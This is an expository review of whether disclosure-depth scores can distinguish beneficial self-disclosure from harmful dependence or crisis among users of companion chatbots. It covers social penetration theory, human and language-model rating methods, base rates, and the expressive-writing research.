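# Can Disclosure-Depth Scores Tell Therapeutic Openness from Harmful Escalation?

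## Why the same deep disclosure can mean two different things

Self-disclosure is telling a person or a chatbot something personal about oneself, whether a fact, a thought or a feeling. A disclosure-depth score rates how private, vulnerable or personally significant a disclosure is. In some research on counselling and on private writing about hard experiences, deep disclosure is associated with modest benefits, but among people who use chatbots for companionship, it is often associated with lower well-being. The score can be equally high in both cases.

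Suppose a chatbot receives this message: "Since my mother died I keep thinking I let her down, and I have never said that to anyone." The sender might be a woman a few months into her grief who thinks about what she wrote for some days and then tells her brother much the same thing. Or it might be a man who has stopped returning his friends' calls, writes to the chatbot every night, and no longer tells anyone else anything that matters to him. A rater who doesn't know who sent the message would correctly give it the same score in either case, because the two disclosures are equally deep.

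### Breadth and depth

Farber (2006), in *Self-Disclosure in Psychotherapy*, traces modern research on self-disclosure to the psychologist Sidney Jourard, who defined it as letting other people know one's true self. Farber objects that this leaves open what a "true self" is. A rating scale avoids this problem because it measures only what the person says. Jourard also thought that people come to know themselves by disclosing. Putting a thought into words brings up further memories, and a listener's question may lead the speaker to something new. This is one reason to expect deep disclosure to help, though part of the benefit depends on how the listener responds.

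Breadth is the range of topics a person opens up about, and depth is how far they go into any one of them. The textbook chapter *Social Penetration Theory* describes a student who tells his roommate every detail of his romance but keeps quiet about his father's alcoholism and his own dyslexia. The chapter compares this depth without breadth to a summer romance. A casual friendship covers many topics but none of them deeply.

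*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the depth of disclosure from its amount (how often and how long a person discloses), its honesty, and the person's willingness to disclose. A depth score would rank someone who writes a chatbot one sentence about a miscarriage far above someone who sends it four hundred messages in a week about football and lunch, although the second person may use the chatbot much more.

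*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) divides disclosure depth into levels that run from public facts through preferences and personal meaning to emotional vulnerability. The message about the mother would fall at or near the top.

### Social penetration theory

Most work on disclosure to chatbots draws on social penetration theory, which the social psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in a 1973 book. *Social Penetration Theory*, a chapter outline from the textbook *A First Look at Communication Theory*, summarises the theory's central claim that closeness develops only if two people move gradually from superficial to intimate exchange. Altman and Taylor compared a personality to an onion. The outer layers hold what anyone can find out, such as a person's job or home town, and the core holds values, fears and unresolved conflicts. Disclosure moves inward through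 these layers, which get harder to penetrate near the core.

The theory predicts that people share outer-layer information earlier and more often than private information. It also predicts that one person's openness tends to draw out the other's, especially at the start, and that disclosure deepens quickly at first and then more slowly. If the relationship fails, the theory expects the two people to close off the layers, usually one at a time.

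Whether the process continues depends on how people weigh its rewards against its drawbacks. A person who discloses may gain understanding and company, but risks ridicule or betrayal. Altman and Taylor took from social exchange theory the idea that people also compare a relationship with the best alternative open to them. This explains why some people stay in relationships that make them unhappy when they think their alternatives are worse.

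A chatbot changes this calculation. As Hwang and colleagues point out, it is available at any hour for little or no money, and users need not worry about annoying it or being judged. Being vulnerable therefore feels less risky, which weakens the main reason to hold back. If the man in the example has let his friendships lapse, the theory also implies that he will keep using the chatbot even if it doesn't satisfy him, as long as it is better than an evening alone. His disclosures could keep deepening while his life got worse, and this would be consistent with the theory.

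Social penetration theory is about closeness, which is different from well-being. Even as an account of closeness, it has critics. Altman himself first treated growing openness as the main direction of a relationship, but later gave equal weight to the wish for privacy. The communication scholar Sandra Petronio thinks it simplistic to equate self-disclosure with closeness. The theory provides a good vocabulary for interpreting a score and a reason to look at change over time, but no rule for deciding when deepening disclosure is good for the person doing it.

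### Writing, counselling and chatbots

In expressive writing exercises, people privately describe their deepest thoughts and feelings about a difficult experience, usually over several short sessions. They have no listener to please or grow attached to, and the exercise comes to an end.

Counselling and psychotherapy involve a listener, but under unusual rules. Farber describes therapy as one of the rare situations in which talking about oneself is necessary as well as appropriate. Freud's "fundamental rule" was that patients should say whatever came to mind. Near-total confidentiality makes speaking less risky, and a trained person decides what to do with what the patient says. Deep disclosure is part of the work, so it is hardly a warning sign in itself.

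Companion chatbots are conversational AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. California's statute, *CA SB243*, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. They must also be able to sustain a relationship over many interactions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The forum adds that New York's definition, unlike California's, refers to a chatbot's ability to remember the user's history or to start conversations unprompted. In practice the category is hard to delimit, because people seek companionship from general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as from dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI, as Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) note in *Tool or Companion?*

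A companion chatbot replies, as a counsellor does, but people can confide in it without anyone else present, as they can in a diary. Unlike a course of counselling, the conversation has no planned end. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) says that disclosure to a chatbot may bring emotional relief, but warns of risks in digital settings that lack clear boundaries or protective social norms.

### Dependence and crisis

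Two kinds of harm come up in discussions of deep disclosure to chatbots: emotional overreliance and crisis. Emotional overreliance means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. This dependence builds over weeks or months. No single message establishes it, because the evidence is what the person keeps doing and has stopped doing. A crisis is an immediate danger, above all of suicide or self-harm, and may show in one message from a first-time user.

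Companies already measure these harms separately. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes one set of criteria for suicide and self-harm and another for emotional reliance. The reliance criteria cover signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI also lists emotional reliance and self-harm in separate rows in its published test results for GPT-5.

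Chinese law attaches different duties to excessive dependence and threats to life. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), rules in force since July 2026 require a provider to act when a user shows signs of excessive dependence. The provider must remind the user that the content is AI-generated and show a notice for every two consecutive hours of use. When it detects a threat to life, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. These responses are not interchangeable, since a notice about screen time would be inadequate for a suicidal user and loneliness alone would not normally call for contacting someone else. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to operate an AI companion without a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal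 ideation or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

The two harms can occur in the same person, and OpenAI notes that some users show signs of both. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Anyone who asked whether she had people to turn to would have heard a reassuring answer, without learning that she was not telling them about these thoughts.

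A crisis is also not always obvious from a single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own but take on a different meaning when read with earlier signs of distress. Such a request might score very low for depth. Dependence can also involve little disclosure, if a user mostly makes small talk with a chatbot but does so in place of talking to other people. A depth score can therefore miss either kind of harm, and it can also raise false alarms about people who are grieving normally.

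### What a score would have to do

A score can separate two groups only if its values differ between them. Imagine 1,000 chatbot users, of whom 100 are in harmful escalation, meaning that their disclosure is deepening alongside growing dependence, withdrawal from people, or worsening distress or danger. The other 900 are talking through something hard and benefiting from it. Suppose 80 per cent of each group send at least one message with the top depth score. An alarm triggered by that score would flag 80 users in harmful escalation and 720 of the others. One in ten flagged users would be in harmful escalation, the same proportion as among all 1,000 users.

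In general, the odds of harm after seeing a high score are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

odds of harm given a high score = prior odds of harm × P(high score | harmed) ÷ P(high score | helped)

Here P(high score | harmed) is the share of harmed users who get a high score, and P(high score | helped) is the share of helped users who do. In the example both are 0.8, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. If only 40 per cent of helped users got a high score, the ratio would be 2. The alarm would then flag 80 harmed users and 360 helped users. About 18 per cent of flagged users would be harmed, up from 10 per cent when the ratio is 1, but more than four in five alarms would still be false.

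When a harm is rare, a larger share of flagged conversations are false alarms. OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system catches.

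A depth score may distinguish deep disclosure from shallow very well, as it was designed to, and still be useless for telling therapeutic openness from harmful escalation. Even a finding that deep disclosers are worse off on average than shallow ones would not distinguish the two senders of the message about the mother, since both are deep disclosers. Additional information could help if it differs between people whose disclosures are equally deep.

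Trajectory, the sequence of scores over turns, sessions or months, is one of three main candidates for telling these cases apart. The grieving woman's scores might climb for weeks and then fall, while the man's stay at the top. But a fall can also mean that someone has given up on being understood, and a long plateau can mean slow, useful work. Kwok and colleagues stress that different histories can lead to the same current disclosure, and they built a test that varies the history while holding the current message's depth fixed. The test measures how chatbots respond, so it does not show which histories are bad for users.

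Pacing is how fast disclosure deepens relative to time, number of turns and the age of the relationship. The same move from small talk to a painful secret could take four months or twenty minutes. Farber mentions the danger of "sharing too much too soon", and EBSCO's *Self-disclosure* notes that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the history between the two people. These are norms for human relationships, however. A patient may tell a therapist a great deal in the first hour because therapy is meant for that, and someone may choose a chatbot for a single hard conversation for much the same reason.

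Context covers facts outside the depth score that change its meaning, such as the user's purpose, other support and reliance on the chatbot, as well as the chatbot's replies. The two senders differ most plainly in context, but it is also the hardest candidate to observe because much of it lies outside the conversation. Gathering it also intrudes on users' privacy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an earlier draft of China's rules called for providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence "so long as user privacy is protected". That condition may be hard to meet when the assessment depends on details of users' private lives.

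Developers want such scores for monitoring, evaluation and training. A score would help them find live conversations that need a different response or a human reviewer. It would also help them compare models before release, for instance by checking whether one leads users to rely on it exclusively. In training, the score could serve as a reward, a number that the model is adjusted to increase. OpenAI says it uses its written criteria for sensitive conversations to teach its models and to track their performance before and after deployment.

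Training is the most demanding of these uses. A score that only correlates with harm can still be a useful warning, because a person can look into the case before acting. A score used as a reward changes how the chatbot behaves, so raising the score has to leave users better off. *Alter egos alter engagement* already treats deeper disclosure to a chatbot as an improvement, with mental well-being as the aim. A chatbot trained to seek depth for its own sake would encourage the grieving woman to say what she needed to say, but it would also encourage the man to come back the next night and say more. Training it to avoid depth would discourage both of them from confiding in it.

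## How disclosure depth is scored

Researchers measure disclosure depth either by asking people how much they disclose or by having trained coders or a language model rate what they said. This invented message to a chatbot scores near the top on some measures and near the bottom on others: "When I was nineteen I hit my brother with a bottle and he lost an eye. I told everyone he fell."

### Questionnaires and counts

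In *The Rise of AI Companions*, participants rated seven statements about how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots, each on a scale from 1 to 7. This questionnaire measures a person's general willingness to confide, so it can't score the bottle message itself. Someone who confessed to the assault and regretted it an hour later might report very little willingness.

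In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. After each session, participants rated how much they agreed that the conversation had been "intimate or deep". At the end of the study, they filled in a self-disclosure index, with items such as their deepest feelings and things they felt guilty about. The researchers also used Google's Gemini model to split messages into separate statements and count those that disclosed a feeling, an opinion, a personal experience or a fact about the speaker.

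Participants gave similar questionnaire answers whether or not their chatbot remembered earlier sessions, but in an exploratory analysis, the number of disclosures rose faster with memory, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 without it. This count measures the amount of disclosure, not its depth. Opinions were the most common kind of disclosure counted, so a string of opinions about a cousin's wedding could easily score higher than the bottle message, which contains only two or three countable statements.

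A different weakness of the daily rating is that a conversation may feel deep because of what the chatbot said. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings and suggested the way the AI responded as one possible reason.

### The Experiencing Scale

Depth of experiencing is how far a speaker explores feelings and makes meaning of them. The psychologist Eugene Gendlin and his colleagues developed the Experiencing Scale to rate it from 1 to 7 in psychotherapy sessions. According to Babl, grosse Holtforth and colleagues (2016) in *Psychotherapy integration under scrutiny*, raters look at how far clients attend to their inner feelings, put them into words, and use them as information when solving their problems.

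*Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale* (Yim, Muran and colleagues, 2026) describes the speaker as impersonal or detached at stage 1 and as showing confident, integrated emotional insight at stage 7. Coders work from a recording or a transcript and give two ratings. The modal rating is the most common level in the session, and the peak rating is the highest. If ten utterances score 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 6, the modal rating is 1 and the peak is 6, while a plain average would be 1.7. All three are static depth scores, meaning they ignore order, so they would be the same if the 6 had come first.

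The work is slow. Coders typically need at least 20 hours of training, and a 50-minute session can take them about two hours.

The bottle message would score near the bottom of the scale. The sender reports an event and a lie, but not how either felt or what they have meant since. The scale's manual gives a modal rating of 1 and a peak of 2 to a segment in which a patient talks about buying a Siamese kitten for $20, and the bottle message might score little higher.

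### Rubrics for language models

A rubric is a written description of each score, which a person or a language model then applies. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every message in a set of conversations about careers from 0 to 3:

- 0: the speaker reveals nothing about themselves.
- 1: the speaker gives surface facts, such as a job title or a general interest.
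- 2: the speaker describes concrete experiences or difficulties, perhaps with some mild worry.
- 3: the speaker reveals something highly personal and vulnerable, such as a mental health struggle, a serious conflict or being fired.

A score of 2 or 3 counted as deep disclosure. The bottle message could get either score. It reveals a serious conflict, but the full definition of level 3 also requires clearly expressed emotion, and the message has none. The rubric has no rule for a message that meets only half of a definition.

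*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), on AI help with gratitude writing, scores three dimensions of disclosure separately, each from 1 to 3. Factual descriptions without emotion score 1 on the feelings dimension, so the bottle message gets a 1. GPT-5.2 scores each text five times on each dimension. The repeats show how much the model's answers vary, but they can't show whether it makes the same mistake every time. When a text runs past 12,000 characters, the model receives only the first and last 6,000, so a confession in the middle could go unscored.

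*The Rise of AI Companions* rates self-disclosure in each message as none, low or high. The rating is none if the message does not mention the user, low if it mentions the user without sensitive content, and high if it includes personal, sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content. Sensitive content alone is enough for a high rating, so the bottle message is rated high.

### The D1 to D4 rule

Kwok and colleagues assign their four levels, which run from public facts to emotional vulnerability, by a mechanical rule. A language model checks each message for informational, cognitive and emotional disclosure (roughly, facts, thoughts and feelings about oneself). It marks each kind as absent, low or high, and the marks determine the level:

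- D1: all three kinds are absent.
- D2: at least one kind is present, but none is high.
- D3: exactly one kind is high.
- D4: two or three kinds are high.

The bottle message confesses highly sensitive information but expresses no thoughts or feelings about it. Only one kind of disclosure is high, so the rule makes the message D3. However, the written definition of D4 includes information that carries greater sensitivity and interpersonal risk, and one of its example topics is a mistake that the speaker wishes to undo. The confession fits that definition, but under the rule a message can't reach D4 on its facts alone, however sensitive they are.

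D3 also covers a narrow range. To build test conversations for an experiment on chatbots' replies, Kwok and colleagues had one language model write messages at a chosen level and another check them, with up to 12 attempts per message. The first model reached D1, D2 and D4 almost every time, but reached D3 only 77 per cent of the time, after an average of six attempts. Its failed attempts at D3 included messages that scored too high and others that scored too low. One likely reason is that people who state a painful thought tend to state the feeling with it, which makes two kinds of disclosure high. A small difference in how a judge reads one sentence can therefore move a message from D3 to D4.

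### Intimacy and experiencing

The Experiencing Scale measures what speakers do with their feelings, while the other ratings measure intimacy, or how private or emotional the content is. A second invented message makes the difference clearer: "I snapped at Tom about the dishes again. When I stop and notice it, it isn't really anger, it's a sinking feeling that I don't count. I think I could just tell him that."

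The sender looks at a feeling, finds that it differs from what it first seemed, and uses that to decide what to do. This fits the upper half of the Experiencing Scale, although nothing in the message is much of a secret.

| Method | Bottle message | Dishes message |
|---|---|---|
| None, low or high | High | High |
| Feelings, 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Depth rubric, 0 to 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| D1 to D4 rule | D3 | D3 or D4 |
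| Experiencing Scale, 1 to 7 | Near the bottom | Upper half |

The confession scores at least as high as the dishes message on the depth rubric but far lower on the Experiencing Scale. Even the intimacy ratings differ from one another, because some give more weight to the secret and others to the emotion.

Some counselling research links higher experiencing with better outcomes, but a chatbot company that scores its logs for intimacy is measuring something else. The two scores could differ when someone ruminates, which means going over the same distress repeatedly without reaching new understanding or action. A man who tells a chatbot every night that he is worthless and that his wife was right to leave could get the top intimacy score each time, but his experiencing ratings should stay fairly low because he never gets any further with the feeling. The counselling findings would apply to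 intimacy scores only if the two kinds of score rose and fell together in chatbot conversations, which researchers could check by rating the same messages both ways.

### How well raters agree

The simplest test of a rating method is how often two raters give the same score. But raters who guess will also agree some of the time, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

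A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Human raters find intimacy fairly hard to judge. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), four students trained for two weeks to code people's responses in exercises with a chatbot or a robot. They marked each response high or low for descriptive intimacy (facts about oneself) and evaluative intimacy (feelings and judgements). They agreed on about 79 per cent of descriptive ratings and 80 per cent of evaluative ratings. With two options, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, so the kappas, which correct for this, were only .57 and .63.

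The three-level message rating in *The Rise of AI Companions* did better. The language model's labels matched those of three human annotators 92 per cent of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of .89. These categories are probably easier to apply, since one boundary depends only on whether the message mentions the user.

Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini's disclosure counts with those of two human raters on 65 messages. Gemini differed from the raters about as much as they differed from each other, or slightly more. But the messages came from collections that included Reddit confessions, not from the study's own conversations.

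Less evidence supports the two finer intimacy scales. Oh and colleagues report no comparison of their depth scores with human ratings. Kwok and colleagues ran their procedure with two models as judge, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1, on 882 messages each. The writer reached the intended level in 93 per cent of cases under Phi-4 and 88 per cent under GPT-4.1. As they point out, these rates do not measure agreement between the judges. Each judge's feedback changed what the writer tried next, so the two may have scored different messages.

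### ChatGPT and the Experiencing Scale

If a language model could apply the Experiencing Scale, researchers could score far more conversations than human coders have time for. Yim and colleagues tested this with 79 transcripts from the scale's manual. They gave ChatGPT definitions of the seven stages and between zero and ten scored examples, then compared its ratings with the manual's, mainly using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly.

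The researchers' preferred configuration used OpenAI's o3-mini model with five examples. Agreement was about .67 for modal ratings (the abstract gives .67 and the results .68) and .71 for peak ratings, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from roughly .5 to .8. The model's ratings differed from the manual's by an average of 0.78 of a point for modal ratings and 0.69 for peak ratings. The agreement is moderate and falls below the .75 that the researchers give as the minimum for research use.

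Even these figures may overstate the model's performance. Yim and colleagues picked their examples from transcripts that the model had misrated, then excluded those transcripts from the comparison. This was necessary because the model had seen the answers, but it also removed difficult cases from the test. With no examples and all 79 transcripts, o3-mini reached .65 for modal and .64 for peak ratings.

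The results were also unstable. GPT-4o with seven examples reached .77 for modal ratings in one phase and .57 in another. The researchers attributed the difference partly to how they chose the examples, and also to possible changes in ChatGPT and random variation between runs.

The transcripts limit what the test can show. The manual is public, so the models may have been trained on the transcripts, and perhaps on their ratings. Manual examples may also be clearer than ordinary talk. A research assistant removed everything the therapists said, so ChatGPT rated patients' answers without the questions. It also had no access to tone of voice, which Babl and colleagues list among the cues that raters use.

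Yim and colleagues conclude that the results do not justify replacing human coders, and say that tests on independent transcripts are under way. Their data date from early 2025, and newer models may well do better. A good result on therapy transcripts would not show how the scale works on chatbot messages, which are often much shorter and are written without a therapist's guidance.

### Role-play, quotation and hypotheticals

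Two raters can agree perfectly and still misjudge what a message is. For companion chatbots, the most important case is role-play. A user who writes as a dying soldier may produce first-person messages full of fear and regret. None of the depth scales described above has a category for fiction, so raters would score these messages as the user's own disclosures.

A message can score as deep even when nobody has felt what it describes. In Kwok and colleagues' controlled conversations, a language model playing invented people wrote all the deep messages. In one, a character describes a tight chest before sending an email and feeling like a fraud. The judge accepted 99.9 per cent of the 1,890 messages meant for D4 as D4.

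Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o score the chatbots' messages with the same rubric as the users', and told it that only the content mattered. Some of the chatbots had invented careers and setbacks to talk about, and GPT-4o rated some of their messages as deep disclosure. Counting invented stories as disclosure suited an experiment on whether a chatbot's stories prompt users to share their own. In a monitoring system, it would raise false alarms about people who are writing fiction. Ignoring all role-play would also be a mistake, since some users may find it easier to say something true through a character.

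Quoted text causes a similar problem. A user might paste in a desperate text from a sister and ask how to reply. "I can't do this any more" is deeply personal, but the words are the sister's. Akbulut and colleagues address this by instructing Gemini to keep phrases such as "she said" attached to the words they introduce, and to discard statements about other people unless the speaker was directly affected. "My boss fired me" therefore counts as the speaker's own experience. These instructions work only if the user marks the quotation, and people who paste text into a chat often don't.

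Hypothetical statements can also cause errors. In *CARE-SD*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) used small language models to find disclosures in 82 interviews about cybersecurity. They warn that a model may attribute an incident to someone who only discussed it as a possibility, and their prompt excludes hypothetical statements. Hypothetical statements are harder to separate from disclosures in conversations with companion chatbots. The question "What would happen if someone took all of these?" is hypothetical in form, but a system that discarded it could miss a crisis.

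### Privacy norms and missing context

Every intimacy scale contains a judgement about what counts as private. Oh and colleagues, for example, assigned being fired to their top level. Kwok and colleagues based their levels partly on a published ranking of conversation questions that runs from topics such as the weather to topics such as crying in front of another person.

These judgements may not hold everywhere. Where divorce or psychiatric treatment brings shame on a whole family, mentioning it even without emotion may be harder than tearfully describing a bad week is for someone else. A scale that relies on emotional language would still score the tearful account as deeper. Oh and colleagues recruited only native English speakers living in the United States, so we can't tell from their results whether the scale works for other groups.

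The meaning of a message can also depend on the messages around it. "Yes, twice" could be the answer to a question about suicide attempts, and "I killed him and I don't regret it" could be about a video game. Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o score each message alone and told it that it did not need the full context, so "Yes, twice" would get a 0 or a 1 even if it disclosed suicide attempts.

Adeseye and colleagues measured what context adds. Their system reads each answer together with the interviewer's question. It also includes the two previous exchanges when the answer contains a word such as "yes", "it" or "that", or when the model's first output fails a check. The researchers limited this to two exchanges because language models can overlook information in a long text. When they stopped adding earlier exchanges, accuracy fell from .88 to .84 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both missed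 and false disclosures, and the share of unsupported factual claims in the model's output rose from 6 to 11 per cent. The test covered only 12 interviews and concerned the type of disclosure, not its depth.

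## When deep disclosure helps in writing and counselling

The most direct way to test whether deep disclosure helps is to randomly assign people to disclose or not. In expressive writing studies, some participants write about a painful experience while others spend the same time describing something like a pair of shoes. Researchers can't order counselling patients to confide or hold back for months, so the evidence on counselling is mostly correlational.

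### The first experiment

Pennebaker and Beall (1986), in *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, had 46 psychology students write for 15 minutes on each of four consecutive evenings. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and was asked to leave the essay, marked only with a number, in a box by the door. The researchers assigned the students at random to four tasks:

- Control: describe something trivial, such as a living room or a pair of shoes, as objectively as possible.
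- Facts only: describe an upsetting experience without mentioning feelings.
- Feelings only: describe the feelings about such an experience without saying what happened.
- Facts and feelings: describe both.

After each session, the students rated how personal their essay was and how much emotion it revealed. The student health centre later reported how many times each student had visited because of illness.

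| Task | How personal (1 to 7) | Emotion revealed (1 to 7) | Change in negative mood after writing | Illness visits before | Illness visits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.8 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Facts only | 4.4 | 2.5 | +0.6 | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| Feelings only | 5.2 | 5.3 | +1.7 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Facts and feelings | 4.9 | 5.4 | +3.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The before period covered about eleven weeks and the after period six months, so some increase was likely in any case. Only the students who wrote about both facts and feelings had no increase.

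The result is fragile. The difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055), and with only 11 or 12 students in each group, a few extra illnesses could have changed the averages. The researchers had also explained the design to the students before the six months were up, which may have affected who went to the doctor. Pennebaker and Beall called the findings promising rather than definitive.

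Even so, the experiment is relevant to depth scores. The three groups who wrote about upsetting experiences rated their essays about equally personal, with no significant differences, yet only one of these groups avoided a rise in visits. A score for how private the content was would not have identified that group. The message about the brother and the bottle resembles a facts-only essay, since it confesses something terrible but leaves out how the sender feels. A score for emotion would not have identified the group either, because the feelings-only group revealed just as much emotion and had the most visits afterwards. However, the feelings-only group reported fewer illnesses on a questionnaire four months later, so the two health measures gave conflicting results for it.

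### Why writing might help

Pennebaker and Beall started from the idea that inhibition, or keeping quiet about a painful event, takes effort, and that years of this effort strain the body. They cited a survey of people whose spouses had died by suicide or in an accident, in which those who had confided in nobody were the most likely to fall ill over the following year.

If inhibition is the problem, people should gain most from writing about things they have never told anyone. Frattaroli (2006), in *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators*, describes mixed evidence on this. In one experiment, people who wrote about traumas they had kept secret benefited no more than people who wrote about traumas they had already discussed. Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996) asked some participants to write about an invented trauma as if it had happened to them. These participants made fewer visits to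 the doctor than the control group, although they had no secret about the event to disclose. Discarding their essays as fiction would therefore remove writing that apparently helped them.

A second explanation is habituation. In exposure therapy for a phobia, a patient faces the feared thing repeatedly until the fear fades. Writing about a painful event on several days might make the memory less distressing in the same way. If so, people should have fewer intrusive thoughts about the event, but studies disagree on whether they do. Frattaroli averaged 38 studies that measured symptoms of post-traumatic stress and found an effect that was close to zero and not statistically significant.

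Many researchers have instead thought that writing helps people make sense of what happened. When Pennebaker and his colleagues asked participants why writing had helped, most talked about gaining insight and few about letting go. Those who benefited also used more words such as "because" and "know" as the sessions went on. Murray and Segal (1994) describe at least three parts of emotional processing: negative feelings come up, the person's thinking changes, and positive feelings take over. It is hard to make sense of an event without both the facts and the feelings, so this explanation fits the 1986 result.

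The idea that writing helps people by making sense of trauma doesn't fit all the findings. Frattaroli found that instructions designed to promote insight worked no better than the standard ones, though only 4 per cent of the studies used them. In one experiment, people made fewer visits to the doctor after writing about their best possible future instead of a trauma. Frattaroli quotes the psychologist Laura King, who concluded in 2002 that expressive writing has health benefits and that "no one really knows why".

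This uncertainty affects what a score should measure. If disclosure helps by releasing people from inhibition, a score for how secret the content was would track the benefit. If it helps people make sense of events, it would be more useful to rate what the writer does with the feeling, as the Experiencing Scale does.

### How large the benefit is

Frattaroli's meta-analysis combined 146 randomised studies with 10,994 participants and found an average correlation of .075 between disclosing in writing (or, in a few studies, by talking) and having better outcomes. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.15, where d is the difference between the writing and control groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Frattaroli illustrates the size of this effect by assuming that half of all participants improve, in which case 54 of every 100 people in the writing group would improve, compared with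 46 in the control group.

Results varied widely around this small average. The writing group did better in 70 per cent of the studies and worse in 25 per cent. Much of that disagreement could be chance, because an experiment needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.15, and the median study had 60 people in total.

The meta-analyses also disagree. Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, count three that found benefits and three that found none. The earliest, by Joshua Smyth (1998), covered 13 studies and found an effect size of d = 0.47. Meads and Nouwen (2005), in *Does emotional disclosure have any effects?*, reviewed 61 trials and found no effects. Reinhold and colleagues (2018) looked only at symptoms of depression at follow-up, in 39 studies, and found no benefit.

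Part of the conflict arises because the analyses included different outcomes. Frattaroli averaged effects on depression, immune function, school grades and participants' opinions of the exercise, among others. The effect was largest for opinions (r = .159). For psychological health alone the correlation was .056, and it fell to .035 (a d of about 0.07) in studies that followed people for a month or longer. An analysis restricted to later depression could easily find no effect without contradicting these results.

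Researchers are also less likely to publish an experiment that found nothing, and the published studies in Frattaroli's collection showed a larger effect than the unpublished ones (.095 compared with .054). Lee, Kim and Lim (2023), in *Do expressive writing interventions have positive effects on Koreans*, estimated an effect of 0.33, on a scale close to d, from 29 Korean studies. After they corrected for studies that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.16.

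Recent reviews of particular groups found similar results. Salikka, Kylmä and Fröjd (2026), in *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain*, covered 24 studies of several kinds of writing and judged the health effects modest and usually short-lived. Guasconi, Dibennardo and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, found some reductions in distress across seven studies, but also serious dropout. In one study, only 154 of the 1,103 nurses who enrolled finished all five sessions. People who finish may well be the ones who find writing useful.

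How the writing exercise is set up seems to make a difference. Frattaroli found larger effects when people wrote in private, for at least 15 minutes, in three or more sessions, and about fairly recent events. Studies that gave people specific questions or examples had an average effect on psychological health of .094, compared with .011 for studies that didn't. In eight studies that met most of the favourable conditions, the overall effect averaged .20, or a d of about 0.4. The studies differed in many other ways too, so these comparisons can suggest how to run the exercise but can't prove that any one feature matters.

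On this evidence, an average person can reasonably expect a small benefit, but perhaps no lasting relief from depression. The experiments compare people told to disclose with people told not to, so they don't show that people who disclose more deeply than others will gain more.

### Longer essays

Rude and colleagues addressed that question more directly. They analysed data from 833 students who wrote online for 15 minutes in three sessions over several days. One group received the traditional instructions to explore their deepest thoughts and feelings. A second group received the same instructions after a passage about accepting emotions, which described painful feelings as something everyone goes through and encouraged students to treat themselves as kindly as they would a close friend. A control group described how they used their time.

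Two weeks later, the three groups' average depression scores did not differ significantly. The effect depended on how much students had written, but only for the acceptance version. Among students who wrote more than about 1,725 words over the three sessions (roughly the top 29 per cent), those given the acceptance instructions were less depressed than both other groups. The traditional instructions did no better than the control task at any length.

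Rude and colleagues treat length as a rough sign of how deeply a person engaged with the writing. They offer three pieces of evidence:

- Students who wrote more said they had followed the instructions more closely (r = .20).
- They also felt worse straight afterwards (r = −.16 with mood).
- Of those with the longest essays, 34 per cent volunteered a comment about the experience of writing, compared with 14 per cent of those with the shortest.

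The two correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that length shares about 4 per cent of its variation with following the instructions and under 3 per cent with mood.

Length measures how much a person writes, not how deep the writing is, and one of the study's results suggests that the two can differ. The acceptance instructions led students to use a higher proportion of negative emotion words than the traditional instructions did, but their essays were not significantly longer.

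Comparing long writers across groups also creates a statistical problem. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but students chose how much to write, and the instructions influenced that choice. The control group wrote 1,230 words on average and the acceptance group 1,576. If word counts were roughly normally distributed, about one in seven control students would have passed 1,725 words, compared with about two in five in the acceptance group. The long writers in the control group were therefore more unusual, perhaps more diligent or more fluent, so random assignment no longer makes them comparable to the long writers in the other groups. Rude and colleagues acknowledge that verbal fluency could explain the pattern, and they call for experiments that change people's motivation to engage.

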